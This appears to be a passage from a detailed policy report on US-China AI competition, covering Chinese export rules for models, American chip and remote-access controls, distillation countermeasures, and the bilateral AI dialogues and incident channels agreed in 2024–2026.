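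Ding and Anderson link these changes to the October proposal. The ban on tools for malicious code gives labs a good reason to weaken their models' hacking skills, and the exemption for APIs makes it easier to keep a flagship model closed. But some of the caution started earlier. Z.ai carried out its security review of GLM-5.3 in August, and in the spring Epoch AI noticed Alibaba leaning towards closed releases.

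Tencent released Hy4 in early November, about three weeks after the draft came out. That is too little time to remove material on hacking from a large model's pre-training data and retrain the model. Tencent either began this work before the draft came out, perhaps because officials had told companies what was coming, or used a quicker method after pre-training. If it used a quicker method, anyone with the weights may be able to undo the change with fairly little compute.

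Alibaba also had commercial reasons to close its flagship model. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, where it can charge customers to use a large model, so it gives up more revenue than a startup would by publishing its best one. It might have closed the flagship regardless of what MOFCOM proposed.

None of these companies has said it is slowing down, and a lab that withholds or weakens its public models can still train stronger ones and use them inside China. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If so, the government may want the labs to keep developing it without sharing it.

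### What Beijing says it wants

Xi Jinping set out the official position on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster disagrees because the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, written before the current kind of language model existed. Xi also made "ensure security and controllability" the second of his four points, and ended by urging better measures against loss of control.

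Chinese officials have long paired development with security in this way, and the regulation on generative AI gives the two "equal emphasis". Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so a call for "secure" AI can mean AI that stays under human control, AI that doesn't help hackers, or AI that is politically acceptable to the Party. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Announcement 48, which came two months later, suggests that officials want advance notice of important releases but want to let nearly all of them go ahead.

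Beijing has good reasons to let its labs keep releasing open models. Companies around the world now use these models in their everyday work, and some may later buy Chinese cloud services. Webster adds that cheap open models threaten the prices American labs charge, which must appeal to a government that resents American chip controls. Open models also help China's diplomacy. MOFCOM promises easier technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and says it will help poorer countries build up their AI capabilities. This offer would be worth less if China's best models were closed.

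The government also wants Chinese companies to use AI much more at home. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Existing models could do much of this, so the plan doesn't require a race to superintelligence, but it would be hard to reconcile with a long pause in training.

In September 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's call for labs to slow down. The refusal is understandable, since under his plan China would join only at the last stage and face tighter chip controls in the meantime. It doesn't rule out other kinds of slowdown, but Chinese officials haven't proposed terms of their own. In October, the commerce ministry said it wanted to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and loss of control, but it didn't mention limits on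 training.

China's domestic record gives some reason to take its statements on safety seriously, although some Americans suspect they are only for show. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and study the risks of advanced AI. A national standards committee published a safety framework in 2024 and expanded it a year later, with loss of control and the misuse of open models among the risks it covers. In early November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, an official at the economic planning agency said the country would build security measures into the development process and that new safety standards were coming.

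So far, none of these documents would oblige DeepSeek to stop a training run. The 2024 commitments are voluntary and, unlike the ones that companies signed in Seoul, don't include a pledge to say when a model would be too dangerous to develop. The framework is advice. Voluntary standards can become important in China, because regulators often base inspections on them, as they did with the tests for chatbots.

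### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise, though people often predict that it will. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to go through platforms that verify identities and monitor what users post, and the strongest open models need expensive hardware. The models also have some political censorship built into their weights.

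He considers a threat to China's own computer systems more plausible. The October draft gives his view some support, since the ministry justified it partly by the danger that terrorists or other "non-state actors" might attack critical infrastructure. But in the best-documented attacks with Chinese models in 2026, the China-linked group Vapor Panda hit targets in other countries. Openness has so far done Beijing little harm, and a serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks with a Chinese model would test its policy much more severely.

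If that happened, the government could tighten the rules quickly, because under the draft it would only have to replace automatic licences with real reviews for models above a certain level of ability. The same change would let China carry out its side of an agreement on publication, and officials already know from the registration system which labs are about to release something. Enforcement wouldn't be perfect, because companies classify their own technology and an employee could post the weights anonymously. But few labs would openly defy the ministry, given what happened to Ant and Didi.

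A limit on training would need different powers. Export rules apply only when technology leaves China, so a lab could train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, keep it in Hangzhou and supply it to Chinese companies or the army without MOFCOM's permission. To prevent this, officials would need to know which data centres were running large training jobs and have the authority to stop them. Beijing could probably give itself that authority within weeks. But a training limit, unlike an export limit, would restrict China's own use of AI, and the government has given no sign that it wants that.

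## Do chip and access controls bring China closer to an agreement?

American controls have probably slowed the Chinese labs, but there is little sign that they have brought Beijing closer to an agreement on pacing. They could still help by extending the American lead, which would give American labs more time to slow down before a Chinese lab overtook them. Washington could also offer to lift some controls in return for Chinese restraint. So far, it has eased controls in return for minerals, not AI restraint, and Beijing objects to each new control.

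### How the chip controls work

The present controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. Shortly before the change, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. If that is the aim, a larger lead would never be a reason to relax the controls.

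BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. The 2022 rule also depended on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model underlying R1.

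Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory that makes it good at running trained models. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

China could escape limits on chips by making its own, so the United States also restricts the machines Chinese factories would need. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and repeat some steps, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2024, BIS extended its rules to some foreign-made equipment that contains American chips or is made with American technology,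 according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor.

### What China may buy

The H200 is the best AI chip Nvidia may sell to China. It computes as fast as the H100, has more memory, and has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) to review each application separately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that a chip's TPP be below 21,000, that sellers check their customers, and that China receive at most half as much of a product as American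 customers do. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify; the B200, for example, has a TPP of 36,000.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of what the sellers had requested. The figures come from a House committee report that Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) summarises. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all 879,868 were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 258,000 newer Blackwell B300s.

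Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s there. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* mentions growing scrutiny in Washington. According to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*, Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers who were trying to develop their own chips. Both explanations may be right. Reuters had reported a year earlier that Beijing was telling state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

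### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in another country. American rules covered shipments of chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing time was a service they didn't cover. BIS knew of the problem by October 2023, when it asked for advice on how to treat cloud computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

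BIS issued a rule on 16 November to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The remote-access requirement applies in every foreign country. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'". According to the National Law Review article, 758 H200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed this limit, which also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and assume that the centre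 exceeds the limit, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.

The destination requirement applies to shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. Recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have a US parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply to the remote-access requirement. The table applies both requirements to some hypothetical cases.

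| Data centre | Customers | Destination licence | Remote-access licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No Chinese companies | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Alibaba rents 1,000 H200s | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | No Chinese companies | Yes | No |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | Alibaba rents 1,000 H200s | No | Yes |
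| Any owner, in Virginia | Alibaba rents 1,000 H200s | No | No |

The last case is odd, but the rule covers only chips that leave the United States. It also exempts chips that a Chinese company uses only to recommend products or videos, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

The limits on chips used in China and chips rented abroad don't fit together well. Alibaba's allocation of 75,000 chips for use in China is about 100 times the number of H200s it could rent from a data centre in Malaysia before the exporter needed a licence. The rental rule does more to restrict Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't buy at all.

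It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS will decide each case separately. Chinese AI companies were trying to secure foreign capacity before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, then claimed much of that power even though Congress has not passed the bill.

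The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing in 2025. The Diffusion Rule included an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, so the United States formally ended a control on model weights a month after China proposed one.

### Effects and leaks

Some of the best evidence that chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from Chinese executives. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Zhipu was reportedly delayed after it lost access to chips it had been renting. If so, rented chips matter even to a lab that has kept up well, though training runs are also delayed for many other reasons. The controls can't explain the whole difference in compute, because the Chinese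 startups also have much less money.

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, can't fill the gap yet. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for tighter controls, but Bessent also thinks China is "many years behind" in chips.

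DeepSeek has moved some of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips, with mixed results. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on them, failed, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend chips to run models. Its V4 model can run on Ascend chips, but American officials say DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips it could not legally buy. Training is harder than running a model because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a few faults can hold up all of them. Answering users' questions needs far fewer chips at a time.

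Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. A 2025 report from CNAS estimated the 2024 number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One court case suggests the larger figures are possible. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. They allegedly removed serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers with hairdryers and stuck the labels on dummies, so the real servers could go to China unnoticed, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026).

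The biggest suspected diversion of chips to China involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying. The scandal added to the pressure for the November rule, but Bessent had been pushing for one for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Trump's wish for good relations with Xi had slowed it.

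### Controls on access to models

American labs also set their own limits on who can use their models. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in 2024, and Anthropic banned majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025. To find customers who hide their identity, Anthropic looks for patterns of requests that suggest distillation, checks some kinds of account more closely and shares what it learns with other labs. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it because a reseller that loses one account can open another.

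In April 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, promising to share information about distillation campaigns with American labs, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies responsible. The memorandum imposed no penalties. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that the practice is illegal. Anthropic also expects chip controls to help, since a lab needs enough compute to use the answers it collects.

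The US government's most drastic step was the June order against foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to a British hospital just as it did to a Chinese lab, and Anthropic widened the effect by switching Fable 5 off for everyone. This gave foreign customers a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup, which works against the American aim of spreading American AI. The order also gave Beijing nothing to negotiate over, because the administration lifted it within three weeks without asking China for anything.

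### A longer lead

Controls can give the United States more room to slow down by lengthening its lead. The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much time they might add. In it, the follower gains *a* points a year on its own and another *k* × *G* points a year by learning from a leader who is *G* points ahead. For the mixed follower, *a* is 5 and *k* is 1.6. If a chip shortage cuts *a* to 3, or barriers to learning from American models halve *k*, the gap widens until the follower is again improving as fast as the leader, at 15 points a year. This happens when *G* = (15 − *a*) / *k*.

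| Change | a | k | Lead | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.6 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Fewer chips | 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Less learning | 5 | 0.8 | 10 months | 16 months |
| Both | 3 | 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months |

With these invented numbers, the chip shortage adds only one month to the lead but four months to the time the follower needs to catch up, so the published gap alone understates the effect of chip controls. The gap would take a year or two to reach its new size. Halving k is optimistic, because Chinese labs learn from American papers and products as well as through distillation.

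Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, offshore access and distillation. That would be enough for the extra year or two Amodei wants to spend on safety. The company also says that labs and governments take fewer precautions when the race is close, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

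But a lead only makes a slowdown possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another, and the US government has never said how large a lead would be enough. The claim about talks is also weak. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up once an international system controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their monopoly until then. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, but this history doesn't suggest that a large lead makes the other side more willing to negotiate.

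Jeffrey Ding, writing in ChinAI, criticises Anthropic's paper for treating questionable assumptions as certain, including its dates. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and in the new paper Anthropic expects it by 2028. Ding thinks AI may take a decade or more to affect national power. Chip controls would then bring less benefit, and their drawbacks would have time to grow as China developed advanced chips and suppliers reorganised to avoid future American controls. He also says tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants, though he accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile.

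Much of this disagreement is about timing. If AI becomes decisive by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 comes too late to matter, and Anthropic's case for controls is strong. If AI becomes decisive later, as Ding expects, the same controls could leave the United States with less influence when it needs it. The damage to trust matters even on the shorter timeline, because an agreement that has to work before 2028 would need Beijing's cooperation now.

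Chip controls also encourage open-weight releases, which no agreement can undo, because Chinese startups publish their models partly for lack of chips to serve users. With more chips, Moonshot might keep its best models closed, as Alibaba has begun to do. But it could also train stronger models, so selling it chips only to discourage open releases would be risky.

### Containment and China's own chips

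Beijing has some reason to see pacing as a form of containment, since Amodei wants to combine it with tighter chip controls. Sullivan stated the aim of the controls without naming any condition that China could meet, and Anthropic wants to preserve a lead over China's government no matter how safe China's labs become. A Chinese official who reads these statements could conclude that if China slowed down, it would lose its place in the race and still face the controls.

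After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. New controls evidently don't stop the two governments from talking, but Beijing gives up much less by talking about safety than it would by accepting limits on its labs.

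It is harder to say whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before 2022 and that China still can't make enough good ones. That spending shows that Beijing wanted its own chips before the American controls, but not whether Chinese customers would have bought them. Before the controls, labs had little reason to struggle with Huawei's hardware and software because Nvidia's were better. Now Huawei has customers with few alternatives, and engineers at labs such as DeepSeek help it find and fix faults. The controls on chipmaking equipment, however, slow the industry by limiting how many chips Huawei's suppliers can make. On present evidence, the equipment controls have the larger effect, but that could change if Chinese companies learn to build the equipment themselves.

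China would also be harder to include in an agreement if it had its own chips, because American chips could help check compliance and Huawei's would be outside American control.

### Trading controls for restraint

A control is useful in bargaining only if its owner will lift it when the other side complies and keep it when the other side doesn't. Let V be what lifting the control is worth to China and C what the requested restraint would cost it. Let p be the chance that Washington lifts the control if China complies, and r the chance that Washington lifts it anyway. China gains from the deal only if

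(p − r) × V > C

Suppose V is 10 and C is 4. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the left side is 7, which is more than C, so China should accept. If Washington will never lift the control, p and r are both 0, and China gets nothing for its restraint. If Washington seems likely to lift it soon anyway, and r is 0.6, the left side falls to 2, which is less than C, so China does better by waiting.

Recent American statements suggest both problems. On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump had drawn a "very firm line" at the H200 and that he didn't expect the policy to change. He also said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A fixed policy offers Beijing nothing for better behaviour. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that Trump told Fox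 News he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", once newer chips had replaced them. He set no condition for China to meet, so China's best response is to wait.

Washington's record also gives Beijing a reason to wait. Washington stopped H20 sales, allowed them again within three months, and then approved a much better chip before the end of the year. Congress may soon make the policy firmer. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers are trying to attach to the annual defence bill, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. An unconditional ban would lower r, but also p. To create leverage, Congress could let the president waive the ban in return for specific limits on Chinese AI, which would keep p high and r low.

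American controls have been part of bargains before. In July 2025, Bessent described the restrictions on the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. China announced new restrictions on rare earths in October, and after Trump met Xi, both sides suspended their measures (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The American suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025).

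These deals show that Washington will trade a control if it wants something badly enough, and that Beijing has controls of its own to trade. The United States did not get any limit on AI in either case. Each side could bring back its suspended rule if the other broke the deal, and an AI agreement could copy that feature.

The United States could withdraw access to rented chips more easily than it could take back chips it had sold. If it sold China Blackwells in return for a pause, China could keep the chips, break the pause and train faster than before. Selling chipmaking machines would be riskier still, because China could use them to produce chips for years. BIS could instead license a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to rent Chinese labs a fixed amount of compute for as long as China kept to agreed limits. If China broke those limits, the operator could cut the labs off within hours.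 The November rule already allows such licences, since BIS decides each application separately.

Rented chips would be worth less to Beijing than chips it owned, because Washington could take them away. China would probably accept only modest restraint in return for them, such as tests before its labs publish their most capable models. It would also want assurance that Washington wouldn't cut off access over an unrelated dispute about trade or Taiwan.

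## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to the American side, they also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in other military decisions. None of these agreements limits what either country's labs may train or release, and none deals with open weights or chips.

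### Geneva and Lima, 2024

A commentary from Fudan University traces the official AI talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

The two sides issued no joint statement. According to the White House, they compared their approaches to AI risk, and the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. In its own account, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that those restrictions weren't negotiable, so the two sides mostly exchanged objections.

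In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years after Geneva without another official session, given the growing number of incidents. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Biden and Xi went a little further when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two leaders also stressed the need for prudence in developing military AI.

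This is still the clearest agreement on AI between the two countries, because both governments published it in similar words. It required little new from the United States, since its 2022 nuclear review had already promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders didn't define human control or provide a way to check it, and the pledge doesn't cover AI that advises a president or detects incoming missiles.

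### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments described the result differently. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry mentioned promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but not a protocol or non-state actors.

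Bessent's version of the protocol would have had large consequences for Chinese labs, because keeping advanced models from non-state actors would require restricting open-weight releases. Neither government has said that the protocol would restrict them.

### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue hadn't started by early September, when Xiao's article came out. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed the idea of a regular AI dialogue and a system for reporting AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. Bessent and He are also their countries' main trade negotiators, so AI has the attention of officials who meet often and can make deals, but a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

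Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and after the visit each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
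| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the texts are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout in announcing the deal.

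The difference is mostly a matter of politeness, but it could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. The White House evidently uses "SI" to mean all AI, while researchers use it more narrowly. A lawyer could use the narrower meaning to argue that an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion was not an "SI incident" and that nobody had to report it.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that the American proposal in New York covered incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide whether an accident at one of its own companies was serious enough to disclose.

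The governments also agreed to speed up their work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work isn't specific to AI, but it would matter if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the next summit to lead to an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

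The part about testing is the closest thing in the record to the labs' own work. If American and Chinese evaluators compared methods, they might agree on how to recognise a dangerous model. But Bessent described an exchange of practices, so a government could take part fully and still let its labs release any model they liked.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The difference matters because armed forces already use defensive guns on ships that fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. Such guns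 would break a rule about any decision, but perhaps not one about major actions.

The Chinese account doesn't confirm the military pledge. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes a similar version from Xinhua alongside Bessent's claim. Xi's statement is compatible with that claim, but it is a proposal about AI in general and doesn't mention armed forces. The understanding therefore has a weaker basis than the narrower nuclear pledge of 2024, which both governments put in writing.

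It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 4 December. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. If the presidents' hour-long meeting counts as the exchange, the two sides kept their promise, but they could hardly have had time to compare testing methods as well as discuss trade and Taiwan.

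Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. The plans reported so far are about trade. The leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng. Officials haven't named an AI agreement as a goal.

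The summit as a whole is unlikely to produce one either. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had already described in July how Washington was stripping down the agenda.

### What the leaders say they want

Trump wants to talk to China about AI without accepting limits on it. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he said the United States didn't want to "integrate" its AI plans with China's and wanted to keep its technological lead, Lianhe Zaobao reports. He had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

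His administration rejects global rules even more firmly. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the new dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. A deal between the two governments wouldn't necessarily be global governance, since China is the only other country with labs near the frontier. But an administration that objects to control in principle is unlikely to propose limits on American companies.

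Xi speaks much more readily about control. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control. A commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state television noted that the leaders had promised only more cooperation or dialogue on most subjects, but that Xi also spoke of managing AI well. It interpreted this as guarding against misuse and loss of control. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that at APEC he called on the region's economies to deepen their coordination on AI and the digital economy.

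China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue with Washington in September but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. American officials can reasonably suspect that China prefers the UN because many friendly governments sit there, some of which use China's open models.

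Xi's statements are more encouraging for pacing than Trump's, but they commit China to very little. He hasn't said which systems are at risk of escaping human control or what a lab should have to do about it. A government could endorse human control while believing its labs already have it. In the assurance game described earlier, each side has to believe the other considers racing dangerous. Xi's speeches may help slightly to persuade Washington of this, but Trump's remarks give Beijing little reason to expect American restraint.

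### What the agreements leave out

Washington and Beijing have mostly agreed on measures that don't slow either country's AI development. A country gives up little by sharing a warning if it still decides what to share, and neither military wants a machine to start a war. A limit on training would require both countries to give up something they value, and each would have to check that the other was complying.

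Open weights are missing from what the two governments have agreed, even though they bear on the danger Bessent raised in May. He has since said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, and AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak. An American negotiator who wanted to discuss the publication of weights would have to ask China to restrain its most successful labs while some of the largest American companies defend open models at home.

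Chips, by contrast, are missing because Washington doesn't want to bargain over them. It announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks the two sides may prefer to start with farm trade, where they can show results and build trust more easily than on AI or chips.

Experts outside government can discuss some of these subjects more freely. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of informal "Track Two" talks in which American and Chinese specialists from universities and think tanks discuss shared dangers. These specialists can't commit either country to anything, but they could draft the definitions that the September texts lack.

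### How an incident channel works

People have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two governments set up a direct link, which operators tested around the clock. They used written messages because a leader on the telephone might misunderstand the interpreter or answer too quickly.

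The link proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, before Soviet commanders could conclude that America was joining the war. An AI channel would have a similar purpose. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

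A link is more useful if both sides know when to use it. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. An AI agreement could likewise name the events that require a message, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers during a test, or thieves stealing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

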